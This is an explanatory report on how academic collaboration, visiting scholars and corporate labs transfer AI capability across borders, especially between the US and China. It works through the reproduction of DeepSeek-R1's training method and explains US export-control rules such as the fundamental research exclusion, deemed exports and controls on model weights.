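# Academic collaboration and visiting researchers as routes for AI technology transfer

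## What research cooperation can carry across a border

AI research crosses borders when universities run joint projects, host each other's scholars and students, or set up joint institutes, which are teaching or research bodies that a foreign university runs with a local one. It also crosses borders when companies open laboratories abroad and when researchers from different countries write papers together or meet at conferences. Each of these can move some or all of the ability to build AI systems from one country's institutions to another's. This is usually called technology transfer, a term that covers both lawful and unlawful transfer, though most of it is lawful. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China. The number of papers they produce together peaked around 2017 and has since fallen by about a fifth, with AI among the fields that fell furthest, according to the Quincy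 Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*.

Governments worry that a method learned in a civilian laboratory will help a rival's army or companies. Scientists value openness because outsiders catch errors, bring new ideas and let their hosts see what the other country can do. China's leaders also weigh both sides. The Quincy Institute's *China’s Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* describes them as valuing foreign cooperation mainly for what it adds to national capability, while accepting that frontier science needs people, data and know-how to cross borders.

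### The parts of an AI capability

An AI capability is the ability to build or run an AI system of a given strength. It depends on published ideas, code and data, model weights, tacit knowledge, computing power and skilled people, and these cross borders in very different ways.

Ideas cross borders most easily. Researchers in Beijing and Boston can read a paper on a new training method on the same day. Training code and data spread just as fast once a team posts them, but many teams withhold one or both.

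Model weights are the numbers a trained model consists of. Whoever has them can run the model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Having the weights also lets a group skip much of the work of learning how to train such a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek's engineers also trained a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on text that R1 had produced. It then scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. When they instead trained the same small model with their reinforcement learning method, a form of training by trial and reward, it reached only 47%. A group with R1's weights could therefore get further by copying the model's output than by copying the method, at least on this test and at this size, but it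 would still not know how to build R1's successor.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by working beside others rather than from papers or code. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, describe what published reports leave out, including debugging at two in the morning, sudden spikes in the error, and a hard-to-notice software fault that spoiled a run. They restarted one run after training the model on a trillion tokens (word fragments), and some changes that looked good in small experiments failed at full size. They call training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year.

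Computing power is the hardest resource to share across a border because it depends on chips installed in a building. A partner can provide access through an account on a cluster, but the amount is usually small by industrial standards. Hugging Face engineers' usual example is a team with a research grant and the use of 100 Nvidia H100 chips for three months. The world's AI computing capacity equals about 17.1 million such chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

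Researchers bring their tacit knowledge with them and keep producing more. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student opinion piece in The Stanford Review, points out that Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back one researcher, Noam Shazeer, although it already owned most of his earlier research. Transferring this knowledge doesn't take many people either. Hugging Face's engineers estimate that two or three people with enough chips could now do the main training run for a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

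### One method, from the notebook to another laboratory

Newer models have overtaken R1, but it is still a good case for studying what a paper omits. Many groups tried to reproduce it in 2025, and several wrote down where they got stuck.

The method works by trial and marking. The model writes a group of answers to the same mathematics problem, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group,

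$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the mark for answer $i$. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and the tokens in below-average answers less so. To keep each update small, the engineers set a clip range, which removes any reward for pushing a token's probability outside the band

$$1-\varepsilon \le \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} \le 1+\varepsilon$$

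DeepSeek printed the formula in January 2025, and described $\varepsilon$ only as a hyper-parameter, meaning a setting that the engineers choose.

Two months later, a team from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong reported in *DAPO* (2025) that their first run of the recipe scored 30 on AIME, against DeepSeek's 47 with the same Qwen2.5-32B model. The model's answers to a given problem had become nearly identical, so it had little new to learn from. This happened partly because of the clip range, $\varepsilon$, which limits how far one update can shift a token's probability. Most programs set it to 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.08 is already above 1. This keeps unusual steps rare, even those that might open a new line of reasoning. The team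 therefore raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

That was one of several repairs. The score rose to 36 when the team stopped counting answers that had run out of space, to 38 with the wider clip range, to 41 with a graded penalty for length, and to 42 when longer answers counted for more. It reached 50 when they threw out problems that the model always or never solved. If every answer to a problem gets the same mark, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The repairs were cumulative, so these gains do not show what each would add by itself. A handful of small decisions, none of them especially secret, accounted for the 17 points between the first run and DeepSeek's result.

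Someone at DeepSeek already knew that the clip range mattered. A version of the R1 paper dated January 2026 gives the training settings, describes the clip ratio as crucial and credits a team member, Zhibin Gou, with proposing a large one. A foreign researcher who had spent the year before the release working beside the team would have seen runs collapse, learned which setting to change first, and heard which remedies the team had tried and dropped. That researcher could have started at home from a score close to 47. Readers of the first paper had to find all this out for themselves, even the *DAPO* team, most of which worked in the same country as DeepSeek.

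Groups outside China had the same trouble. Within about a week of R1's release, Hugging Face started the *Open-R1* project to rebuild what it called the missing pieces, the training pipeline and the synthetic data. In April, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reported a re-test of several attempts to improve a small R1 model with more reinforcement learning. The gains of 10 to 15% that one group had announced did not appear in the re-test, and only one model, DeepscaleR, showed a solid improvement across the tests. A survey in May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described many critical details as still undisclosed.

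This kind of advantage is temporary. The *DAPO* team published its code and its set of 17,000 problems along with its results, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the technical barriers to such training as at an all-time low. Much of what a year's visit provides is therefore a head start, perhaps of months. The visitor's trained judgement about what to try next probably lasts longer, though none of these experiments measured it.

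Some methods can spread without a visit. Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a model's weights as it trains), came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Chinese developers then used it for the large models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, according to the blogger varunneal. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, also list GLM-5. To make Muon work at that scale, J. Liu's team had to add weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, and adjust the size of the update for each parameter, according to the summary in *MuonAll* (2025). The team then published both changes, along with a 16-billion-parameter model and checkpoints saved during its training. This put the know-how for scaling Muon in print, where any group skilled enough to use it could pick it up.

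### What each route carries

The routes compare roughly as follows in a typical case. A particular agreement can widen or narrow any of them.

| Route | Ideas | Code and data | Weights | Tacit knowledge | Computing power | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | yes | what partners share | if the project trains a model | some | sometimes, by remote account | no |
| Visiting scholar | yes | what the host opens | what the host opens | much | during the stay | for a time |
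| Doctoral training | yes | what the lab opens | what the lab opens | most | during the degree | yes, if the graduate leaves |
| Joint institute | yes | its own | its own | much | its own cluster | yes, it trains local staff |
| Corporate lab abroad | yes | what the parent opens | what the parent opens | much, including industrial practice | what the parent opens | yes, when staff change jobs |
| Co-authored paper | yes | if released | if released | little | no | no |
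| Conference | yes | if released | if released | little | no | contacts only |

A joint project gives partners access to whatever they put in the shared folder. Regular calls also pass on some tacit knowledge, because people mention what went wrong. Every reader of the resulting paper gets the same ideas, so whatever extra a foreign co-author gains comes from the months of work before it. Counting joint papers does not directly measure that gain. Conferences let researchers talk, sometimes about failures, and help laboratories recruit, but they do not give anyone access to a computing cluster or unreleased model weights.

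Visits and doctorates transfer tacit knowledge best, and doctorates transfer more of it because they last for years and teach students how to choose problems. Student writers in the Stanford Review argue that Chinese researchers with American doctorates took home "the tacit art of doing research", but they give no count. Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, count 80 DeepSeek researchers who have had a US affiliation at some point, most of whom are now in China. A visiting scholar learns less than a doctoral student but usually arrives as a trained researcher, and so may know better what to ask. Visitors also teach their hosts, which the table does not show.

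Unlike other forms of cooperation, joint institutes and corporate laboratories stay in the host country. A joint institute trains successive cohorts there, and its equipment remains when the foreign professors go home. A corporate laboratory can pass on industrial practice that universities lack. According to the Stanford Review piece, Microsoft's research laboratory in China produced two of the most influential designs in computer vision, ResNet and the Swin transformer, and trained a generation of researchers who later moved to Chinese employers.

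### The shift of leading work from universities to companies

Universities have less AI technology to pass on than they used to. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, companies built 87, universities built one, and universities and companies built five together. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive, but a few doubtful entries could not account for such a wide margin. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. A visitor to an American computer science department in 2026 will not normally find the weights of a leading commercial system there, or the people who trained it.

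AI developers also give away things that other strategic industries would restrict. Downloadable weights with no limits on use were the second most common form of release in 2025, after paid or controlled access through an interface. Users had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 10.9 million times when Scientific American published *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Models cross borders in both directions. A popular Stanford course on reinforcement learning allowed only Alibaba's models for final projects, according to Stanford Review writers who took it. A group that only wants to run a good model gains more from downloading one than from any exchange programme.

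Universities can still carry a good deal across a border, mainly methods and trained people. Tsinghua's researchers were part of the *DAPO* team, and the fixes they helped find apply to industrial models. But closed models limit even this work. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which compares reinforcement learning techniques, complains that company secrecy keeps outsiders from explaining why a technique helps one family of models and fails on another.

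How far a method spreads after it reaches a foreign university depends on that university's ties to industry. A student who had attended a top Chinese university told the Stanford Review that universities and companies in China share research and infrastructure more closely than those in the United States. One pseudonymous account is not enough to base a rule on, but it is a reason to ask a prospective partner which companies use its computing cluster and hire its students. Military links are a separate question that belongs with the vetting of partner institutions.

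### Exchange, rule-breaking and espionage

Public debate about research ties often conflates lawful exchange, rule violations and spying. The clip range can be used to distinguish them.

A visitor who learns the right setting while working on a project whose results the laboratory intends to publish is taking part in ordinary open exchange. US export law generally does not restrict such work, under its fundamental research exclusion. Even when the transfer is lawful, the visitor may take home more capability than a thief would, and may take it to an employer the host would not want to help.

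A researcher or laboratory can break a rule without transferring any technology. For instance, a professor may fail to tell a funding agency about a paid post at a foreign university, when the post concerns work the professor published years before. Other breaches do involve a transfer, as when a laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign student without the licence it needs. US law treats showing the student the technology as an export to the student's country, called a deemed export, even though nothing has left the campus. Some breaches are deliberate and others come from mistakes on a form.

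Espionage means secretly taking protected information for a foreign government. An engineer who copies a company's unreleased model weights on a foreign state's instructions is committing espionage. An engineer who copies them to start a business is stealing trade secrets, which is also a crime, but calling it espionage requires evidence that a state was involved. An undisclosed affiliation is a reason to ask who employed the researcher and what they had access to, but it is not evidence of a state's involvement.

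## Deciding whether an AI project counts as fundamental research

Most AI research at American universities needs no export licence, even when foreign researchers take part, because the people doing it are free to publish their findings. The fundamental research exclusion depends on that freedom, which a single contract clause can remove, so a university has to read the contract before it asks about anyone's nationality.

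### How the exclusion came about

In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was strengthening its armies with technology from American laboratories. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial from the American Institute of Physics, traces the fight over limits on scientific communication to a 1976 Defense Science Board report. In 1982 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The Corson report concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

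President Reagan built on that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It made openness the policy for fundamental research "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the funding agency must use classification and decide on it before awarding the grant, so researchers know from the start whether their work will be classified. The directive leaves little room for treating unclassified work as too sensitive to share.

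Under NSDD-189, agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the export control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon after the directive was issued of a loophole in it and its cover memorandum. NSDD-189 is also only a presidential instruction to federal agencies, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress. In practice, a laboratory relies on the regulation that puts the policy into export law.

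### The present test

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. Section 734.8 of BIS's *Part 734* contains the fundamental research exclusion, and a project has to meet several conditions to qualify.

The work must be the kind of research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly. Most academic AI research easily meets this test, but product development often does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* distinguishes fundamental research from later-stage development, which is closer to the market and more likely to fall under export controls. The EAR does not require the laboratory to belong to a university,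 so a company's research group can also qualify.

The researchers must also have accepted no restriction on the research for proprietary or national security reasons, and they must intend to publish the results. Under BIS's definition, they intend to publish a result to the extent that they are free to publish it without restriction.

As worded, this definition covers the tacit knowledge a visiting scholar picks up if that knowledge came out of the research and the laboratory is free to publish it, even if nobody ever writes it up. The definition no longer covers the knowledge if the laboratory decides to keep it as a trade secret.

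Sponsors often want to see a paper before publication, and some kinds of review do not stop the work from counting as fundamental research. A sponsor may check a draft to protect patent rights if this delays publication only temporarily, though BIS does not specify a maximum number of days. A sponsor may also check that the paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research centre may go through their employer's own release procedure, and researchers may voluntarily submit work to the US government for review and then follow the outcome.

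Results that a restriction disqualified count as fundamental research again once the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it. The regulation does not say whether the end of the restriction excuses an unlicensed release made while it was in force, and a university should assume that it does not.

### Published information and the arms-export rules

Section 734.7 provides a separate exclusion from the EAR for already published information and software. Unclassified material counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on an open website, in a public library or at a conference that any interested person can attend. The exclusion applies regardless of who produced the material or under what contract.

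The section also covers work that has not yet been published. Researchers can send a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or other people doing fundamental research, as long as they intend to make it public if it is accepted. A draft can therefore go to a co-author in Beijing months before the paper appears. Certain encryption software stays controlled even after publication unless the source code has met extra conditions, which a laboratory should check if its code includes encryption functions.

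The State Department controls weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), not the EAR, and software written to guide a missile would normally fall under the ITAR too. The ITAR has its own, narrower exclusion for fundamental research. It covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so neither a company laboratory nor a joint institute in China can use it. Unlike the EAR, the ITAR does not list prepublication reviews that are allowed under the exclusion. The exclusion also does not apply when the US government funds the research and places specific controls on who may see the results. A project team should determine which regulations apply before relying on the EAR's broader exclusion.

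### What the exclusion leaves under control

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology or software used in it. For example, a chip company might lend a university confidential design files to train a model that lays out circuits. The trained model and the paper may qualify, but the design files do not. Showing those files to a foreign student could be a deemed export and need a licence.

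Physical equipment is also subject to the EAR because section 734.8 applies only to technology and software. A laboratory that ships a server or a sensor to a foreign partner is exporting it, whatever the partner plans to publish.

Remote access to computing power has become a separate problem. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in certain countries, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip throughput. An Nvidia H100 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.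 Hugging Face's example of an academic grant involves a cluster of 100 H100s, which is far below it.

Services can need a licence even when the information behind them does not. The EAR restricts certain activities by Americans that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or some foreign military-intelligence organisations. The ITAR controls helping foreigners design or use weapons. An American professor who advises a foreign missile laboratory may therefore need a licence even if she teaches only from published papers.

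A project that doesn't qualify for the exclusion may still need no licence. If its results are subject to the EAR, the university has to check whether they are on the Commerce Control List, who will receive them and for what purpose. BIS labels items that are subject to the EAR but not on that list "EAR99", and most of those can go to most places without a licence. Without the exclusion, the university has to make these checks for each foreign participant, and a mistake can break the law.

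### Clauses that cost a project the exclusion

University contract offices look for the terms below. Each term's effect follows from section 734.8, though a lawyer would need to read the full agreement to judge a particular case.

| Term | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The sponsor must approve publication | Exclusion lost |
| The sponsor may keep the results as trade secrets | Exclusion lost for whatever it may keep |
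| The sponsor may delay a paper briefly to file a patent | Exclusion kept |
| The sponsor may remove its own confidential information from a paper | Exclusion kept, but that information stays controlled |
| The government may refuse permission to publish | Exclusion lost until the government clears the results |
| Foreign citizens may not take part, or may not see results before publication | Exclusion lost until the team has met every control and may publish |
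| The contract reminds the parties that export laws apply | Exclusion kept |
| The contract notes that the government may classify the work | Exclusion kept |

The last two terms often cause needless alarm. BIS states that a general reference to export law, or a general reminder that the government can classify research, is not a specific national security control.

Side agreements are harder to catch because the contract office may never see them. A professor might sign a non-disclosure agreement to get early access to a company's unreleased model, or accept free computing time on terms that let the provider block a paper. An email promising a sponsor that one result will stay out of the paper could also disqualify that result as fundamental research, because restrictions that researchers accept informally count too. When a project begins, the university should ask each senior researcher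 what else they have agreed to.

### Papers, code, data and weights

Some results of a single AI project can qualify as fundamental research while others do not. The paper is the simplest case. If the researchers are free to publish it, the drafts, the discussions that went into it and the final version are all outside the EAR.

*Training code* gets the same treatment if the team is free to release it. Many teams publish a paper but not the code. If they just never clean the code up for release, it probably still qualifies, since nothing prevents them from posting it. If they decide to keep it proprietary, it becomes subject to the EAR from then on, but the paper describing it does not.

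A dataset may not be "technology" in the legal sense. Under the EAR, the word means information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and other information is outside the regulations. A collection of ordinary street photographs would usually be outside them. Measurements from a controlled radar might be covered, so the team needs to know where the data came from and on what terms it was provided.

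*Weights that the team will release* qualify as fundamental research while the model is in training and count as published once anyone can download them. Some developers approve each person who asks for the weights, or forbid users to pass them on. Weights released on those terms may not count as published, because BIS requires publication "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A limit on using the model differs from a limit on sharing it, but the regulation does not discuss model licences, so a laboratory that plans to rely on this distinction should ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

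*Weights that the team will keep private* are subject to the EAR. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for certain model weights, 4E091, to the control list. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it and the entry in November 2026. Private weights from a university project will therefore usually be EAR99 now, unless another entry describes them.

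Unlisted items of US origin remain under the EAR's controls on particular users and uses, according to Cremean (2025) in *AI Export Controls*. Foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List may not receive items under the EAR without a licence, so a laboratory would need one to send them private weights. The government can also restrict individual models. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both, according to Masnick (2026) in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*.

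A university needs no licence to publish a model's weights on the internet, where any military laboratory can download them, but it does need one to give a copy of an unpublished model to a listed Chinese university. A team that has not decided whether to release its model should record the date when it decides, because a decision to withhold changes what it may send to partners afterwards.

### Three projects

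A publicly funded American laboratory might take an open-weight model, train it further by reinforcement learning, and plan to release the paper, code and new weights. One of its doctoral students is Chinese and a co-author works in Beijing. The original weights are already published, the grant restricts neither publication nor participation, and the results will be free to anyone. The student can therefore work on the whole project, and the co-author can see the intermediate results, without a licence under the EAR. The laboratory would need to reassess this if a company offered confidential data to improve the model, or if the laboratory decided to withhold the weights because the model turned out to be dangerous. Withholding them may well be responsible, but safety is not among the reasons for which BIS allows a review, and the weights would become subject to the EAR.

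A *company-sponsored project* can look just as academic. Suppose a company pays a university to find cheaper ways to train language models, and the contract gives it 60 days to review each paper and the right to refuse publication. The review period is acceptable if the company uses it to check for patentable inventions and its own confidential information. The right to refuse publication disqualifies the project from the day the contract takes effect, even if the company has never used it, because the researchers are not free to publish. Their new methods are then subject to the EAR, and the university must classify them before giving foreign team members access.

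If a company wants a veto over publication, changing the contract is usually better. The company can keep a period for comment, a short delay for patent filings and the right to remove confidential information that it supplied and marked, while the university keeps the final decision on publication. If the company insists on the veto, the university can still do the project, but as controlled research with a plan for who sees what.

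In the *Pentagon contract*, the department funds work on image recognition for drones and allows only US citizens to take part. BIS lists restrictions on non-citizen participation as an example of a specific national security control. The results can qualify as fundamental research only after the team has met all such controls and is free to publish. Until then, the team cannot rely on the fundamental research exclusion to show the code to a foreign student, although it can share a paper anywhere if the Pentagon has cleared it for unrestricted release.

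The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included an official answer to a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The answer was that reporting the research was not subject to the EAR, but that publishing against the department's conditions could bring penalties under other laws. Under the current text, results qualify as fundamental research only when the researchers have satisfied such controls, so a university should not rely on the old answer for work in progress.

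The drone project may also fall under the ITAR. John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, went to prison under those rules for giving Chinese and Iranian students access to restricted Air Force research on drones. Before accepting the citizenship clause, the university should ask the contracting officer whether the work really needs it. The university can cite a Pentagon memorandum on contracted fundamental research, which refers to NSDD-189 and appears in the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. If the Pentagon agrees that the work is fundamental, it can remove the clause; otherwise, the university should stop calling the project fundamental research.

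### Is the exclusion too wide for AI?

Critics of open research ties think circumstances have changed since the Corson report. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank, describes AI as one of several fields that match the Chinese military's idea of modern war, and argues that Beijing acquires capabilities by exploiting foreign research. In *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved Chinese partners. More than 700 of them involved partners with ties to China's defence research and industry.

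AI makes the fundamental research exclusion harder to defend in one respect. The exclusion depends on whether researchers may publish, regardless of how useful their results would be to an army. This was easier to justify when turning a university paper into a weapon took years of engineering. Now a company can use a better training method in its own model within weeks. The 1985 directive acknowledged that universities might become a more serious source of leaks as they worked more closely with government and industry.

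But the committee's figures count joint papers. They do not show what the Chinese partners learned beyond what any reader of those papers could, or how much of that concerned AI. Narrowing the exclusion while still allowing publication would mostly protect the unpublished know-how around the papers, which in the case of R1 was worth perhaps a few months. To protect the ideas too, the government would have to stop publication, which NSDD-189 already allows it to do by classifying the research.

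Defenders of the exclusion add that narrowing it would hurt the United States. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, warns that sweeping restrictions or barring people by nationality would bring in less talent, shrink American research capacity and speed up China's drive to build its own. Simon accepts targeted safeguards in clearly defined sensitive areas, so the disagreement with the critics is partly about which research to restrict. COGR, an association of research universities, wants BIS to preserve the exclusion and has objected to a special deemed-export licensing policy for quantum technology, saying it would complicate compliance.

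The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that most patented or sensitive technology comes from the private sector, while research security focuses on professors. This is especially true of AI, where companies now build nearly all the notable models. The fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover model weights that a company keeps secret. Cremean doubts that controls on AI software would achieve much in general and thinks any future ones should be narrow.

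This evidence supports closer control of particular projects more strongly than it supports narrowing the exclusion across AI. A university group working on autonomous targeting with a Chinese defence laboratory poses a real risk, and the government can classify the work or refuse to fund it. A general rule would also cover thousands of projects on language, medicine and mathematics whose results will be online by the end of the year. This judgement could change if someone showed that foreign partners regularly take home militarily useful know-how that is never published.

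### Attempts to change the rule

BIS last amended section 734.8 in June 2016, and that wording was still in force in August 2026. The November 2026 rule changes other sections of part 734, and BIS's summary mentions no change to the exclusion. In March 2026, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, described NSDD-189 as still current.

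Congress has considered several bills that would restrict funding or researchers without changing the definition of fundamental research. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would bar federal funds for fundamental research in collaboration with a broad group of foreign entities, including Chinese universities that do defence research. It was still a proposal when Mayer Brown reviewed it. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities". According to AIP, the House included it in its version of the fiscal year 2026 defence bill, but it was not in the final law.

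Another amendment to the same bill would have required universities to identify people who had worked on certain Pentagon-funded research related to export-controlled items, keep track of them after they left, and report any later work with designated foreign entities to the Commerce Department. Congress did not enact this one either.

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a broader set of new rules for federal grants, and the Association of American Universities (2026) filed comments on them in July. Zhu's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that the rule could sharply restrict federally funded research with China and quoted critics who feared a near-complete break. The rule was still a proposal in late August. That month the White House also published a science and technology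 strategy that calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

The Pentagon has moved faster than Congress. It barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, and in October 2026 it announced the results of security audits at major universities. More than 80 collaborations ended as a result, according to a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP (*Moolenaar*, 2026). None of this required a change to section 734.8, so an AI project can now pass the export test and still lose its Pentagon funding because of a partner.

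## Deciding whether a foreign researcher's access needs an export licence

The fundamental research exclusion does not cover a sponsor's confidential data or results that a university has agreed to keep private, so the university has to decide who on the team may see them. Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a Chinese student in the United States counts as an export to China, so the university needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to China. Most foreign researchers who work on AI models never see anything that requires a licence, but those who work on chips are more likely to encounter such technology.

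BIS justifies the rule with an argument close to the idea of tacit knowledge. Its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, argue that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. But the rule only restricts know-how about controlled items, so a visitor can usually spend a year learning how an American group trains language models without anyone needing a licence.

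### Working through the rule

The university first checks whether the EAR covers the item. Published material and the results of fundamental research fall outside the EAR, so a student of any nationality may see them. Weapons data falls under the ITAR instead.

If the EAR covers the item, the university has to find out what kind of item it is. The deemed export rule applies to technology, as the EAR defines it, and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It does not apply to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). A Chinese student in Ohio can therefore run a compiled chip-simulation program without causing a deemed export, even if emailing the same program to Shanghai would need a licence. The university also needs the item's classification on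 the Commerce Control List, because the licence requirement depends on both the classification and the country.

There must also be a release, which happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or learns about it in conversation or in writing. Walking past a closed server rack reveals nothing about how to make the chips inside, but an explanation at a whiteboard might. Opening a file in a shared folder can also be a release. Giving someone a password while knowing that it will open controlled files requires the same authorisation as handing over the files. Access to a folder is not a release until somebody looks at the files, but a university would have trouble showing that nobody had looked if the folder had been open for a year.

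US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons under the rule. Everyone else is, including students, visiting scholars and tourists. The university looks at each foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR is stricter because it counts every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, as well as any current permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

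| Researcher | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | China | China |
| Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain | Britain | India and Britain |
| Former Indian citizen, now British | Britain | India and Britain |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | no licence needed | no licence needed |

The EAR's test is easy to apply but is a poor guide to where knowledge will end up. A researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if she plans to move back to Beijing. Chinese citizens who plan to stay in California permanently still count as Chinese until they get a green card. When a person's status is unclear, BIS considers family, professional, financial and employment ties.

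A researcher's employer can matter more than nationality. BIS's FAQs compare two Indian engineers. One used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, and a US company that hires him needs a licence only for technology that would need one for India. The other is on sabbatical from such an organisation but still employed by it. The company needs a licence to show him any technology subject to the EAR, including technology it could share with other Indians without one. Visiting scholars usually remain employees of their home university, so a host should ask about the employer even when the technology is not sensitive.

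Last, the university looks for an exclusion or a licence exception. In June 2026, the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) excluded deemed exports from one licence requirement for certain chip-making equipment and the related software and technology. In September 2024, BIS added other exclusions to avoid disrupting research already under way, and a general licence, with annual reporting, for certain technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. Each exclusion applies to a particular requirement, and another requirement may still apply to the same item, so a laboratory can't assume that an exclusion for one chip technology covers another.

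Similar rules apply to American technology abroad. If a British laboratory shows controlled US technology to a Chinese student, this may legally count as a re-export to China, although some releases to employees from third countries are exempt.

### Operating a chip and knowing how to make one

A researcher who uses an Nvidia H100 learns how to submit jobs, how much memory a model needs and which settings speed up training. None of this would help a company in Shanghai manufacture the chip. The main control entry for chip technology, 3E001, covers information for developing or producing listed chips, which someone who only runs programs on them does not receive.

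Other entries also control technology for "use", which the EAR define as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has long read this to mean all six together, unless an entry names one of them separately, so the control does not cover every student with an account. An ordinary user guide explains how to operate a machine and perhaps how to install it. A vendor's confidential service manual is more likely to be controlled.

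This distinction makes sense for controlling hardware, but it can look odd as a way to control AI capability. The deemed export rule was never designed to limit access to computing time, yet three months on a good cluster may do more for a student's ability to train models than a chip layout that nobody in their home country could manufacture.

### Chips, computers and model weights

The control list covers AI hardware in some detail. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the threshold for the most tightly controlled processors as a total processing performance of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with enough performance per unit of area. An H100 is well above both. Computers containing such chips have their own entry, and entries 3E001 and 4E001 cover the technology for the chips and the computers. A group that designs AI accelerators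 with a manufacturer's help is therefore far more likely to need a licence than one that designs neural networks.

Few export controls apply to AI software. Cremean describes those in place in 2025 as narrowly written and aimed at niche, closed-weight AI. The Biden administration tried once to control the weights of general-purpose models, through entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS reasoned that a foreign group might learn a model's architecture and obtain its supporting code, but could do little without the weights. Producing new weights took thousands of advanced chips, while anyone who stole existing ones could copy them in moments. The rule therefore required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. It used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's capability and set the threshold at $10^{26}$. BIS acknowledged that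 better measures might emerge.

University groups were very unlikely to reach that number. Hugging Face's example of an academic grant, 100 H100s for three months, provides roughly

$$100 \times (9.9\times10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8\times10^{6}) \approx 3\times10^{23}$$

operations, assuming that each chip can do $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations a second and that training achieves 40% of this over 7.8 million seconds. That is less than a three-hundredth of the threshold. The entry would have affected universities mainly when a company lent them a model.

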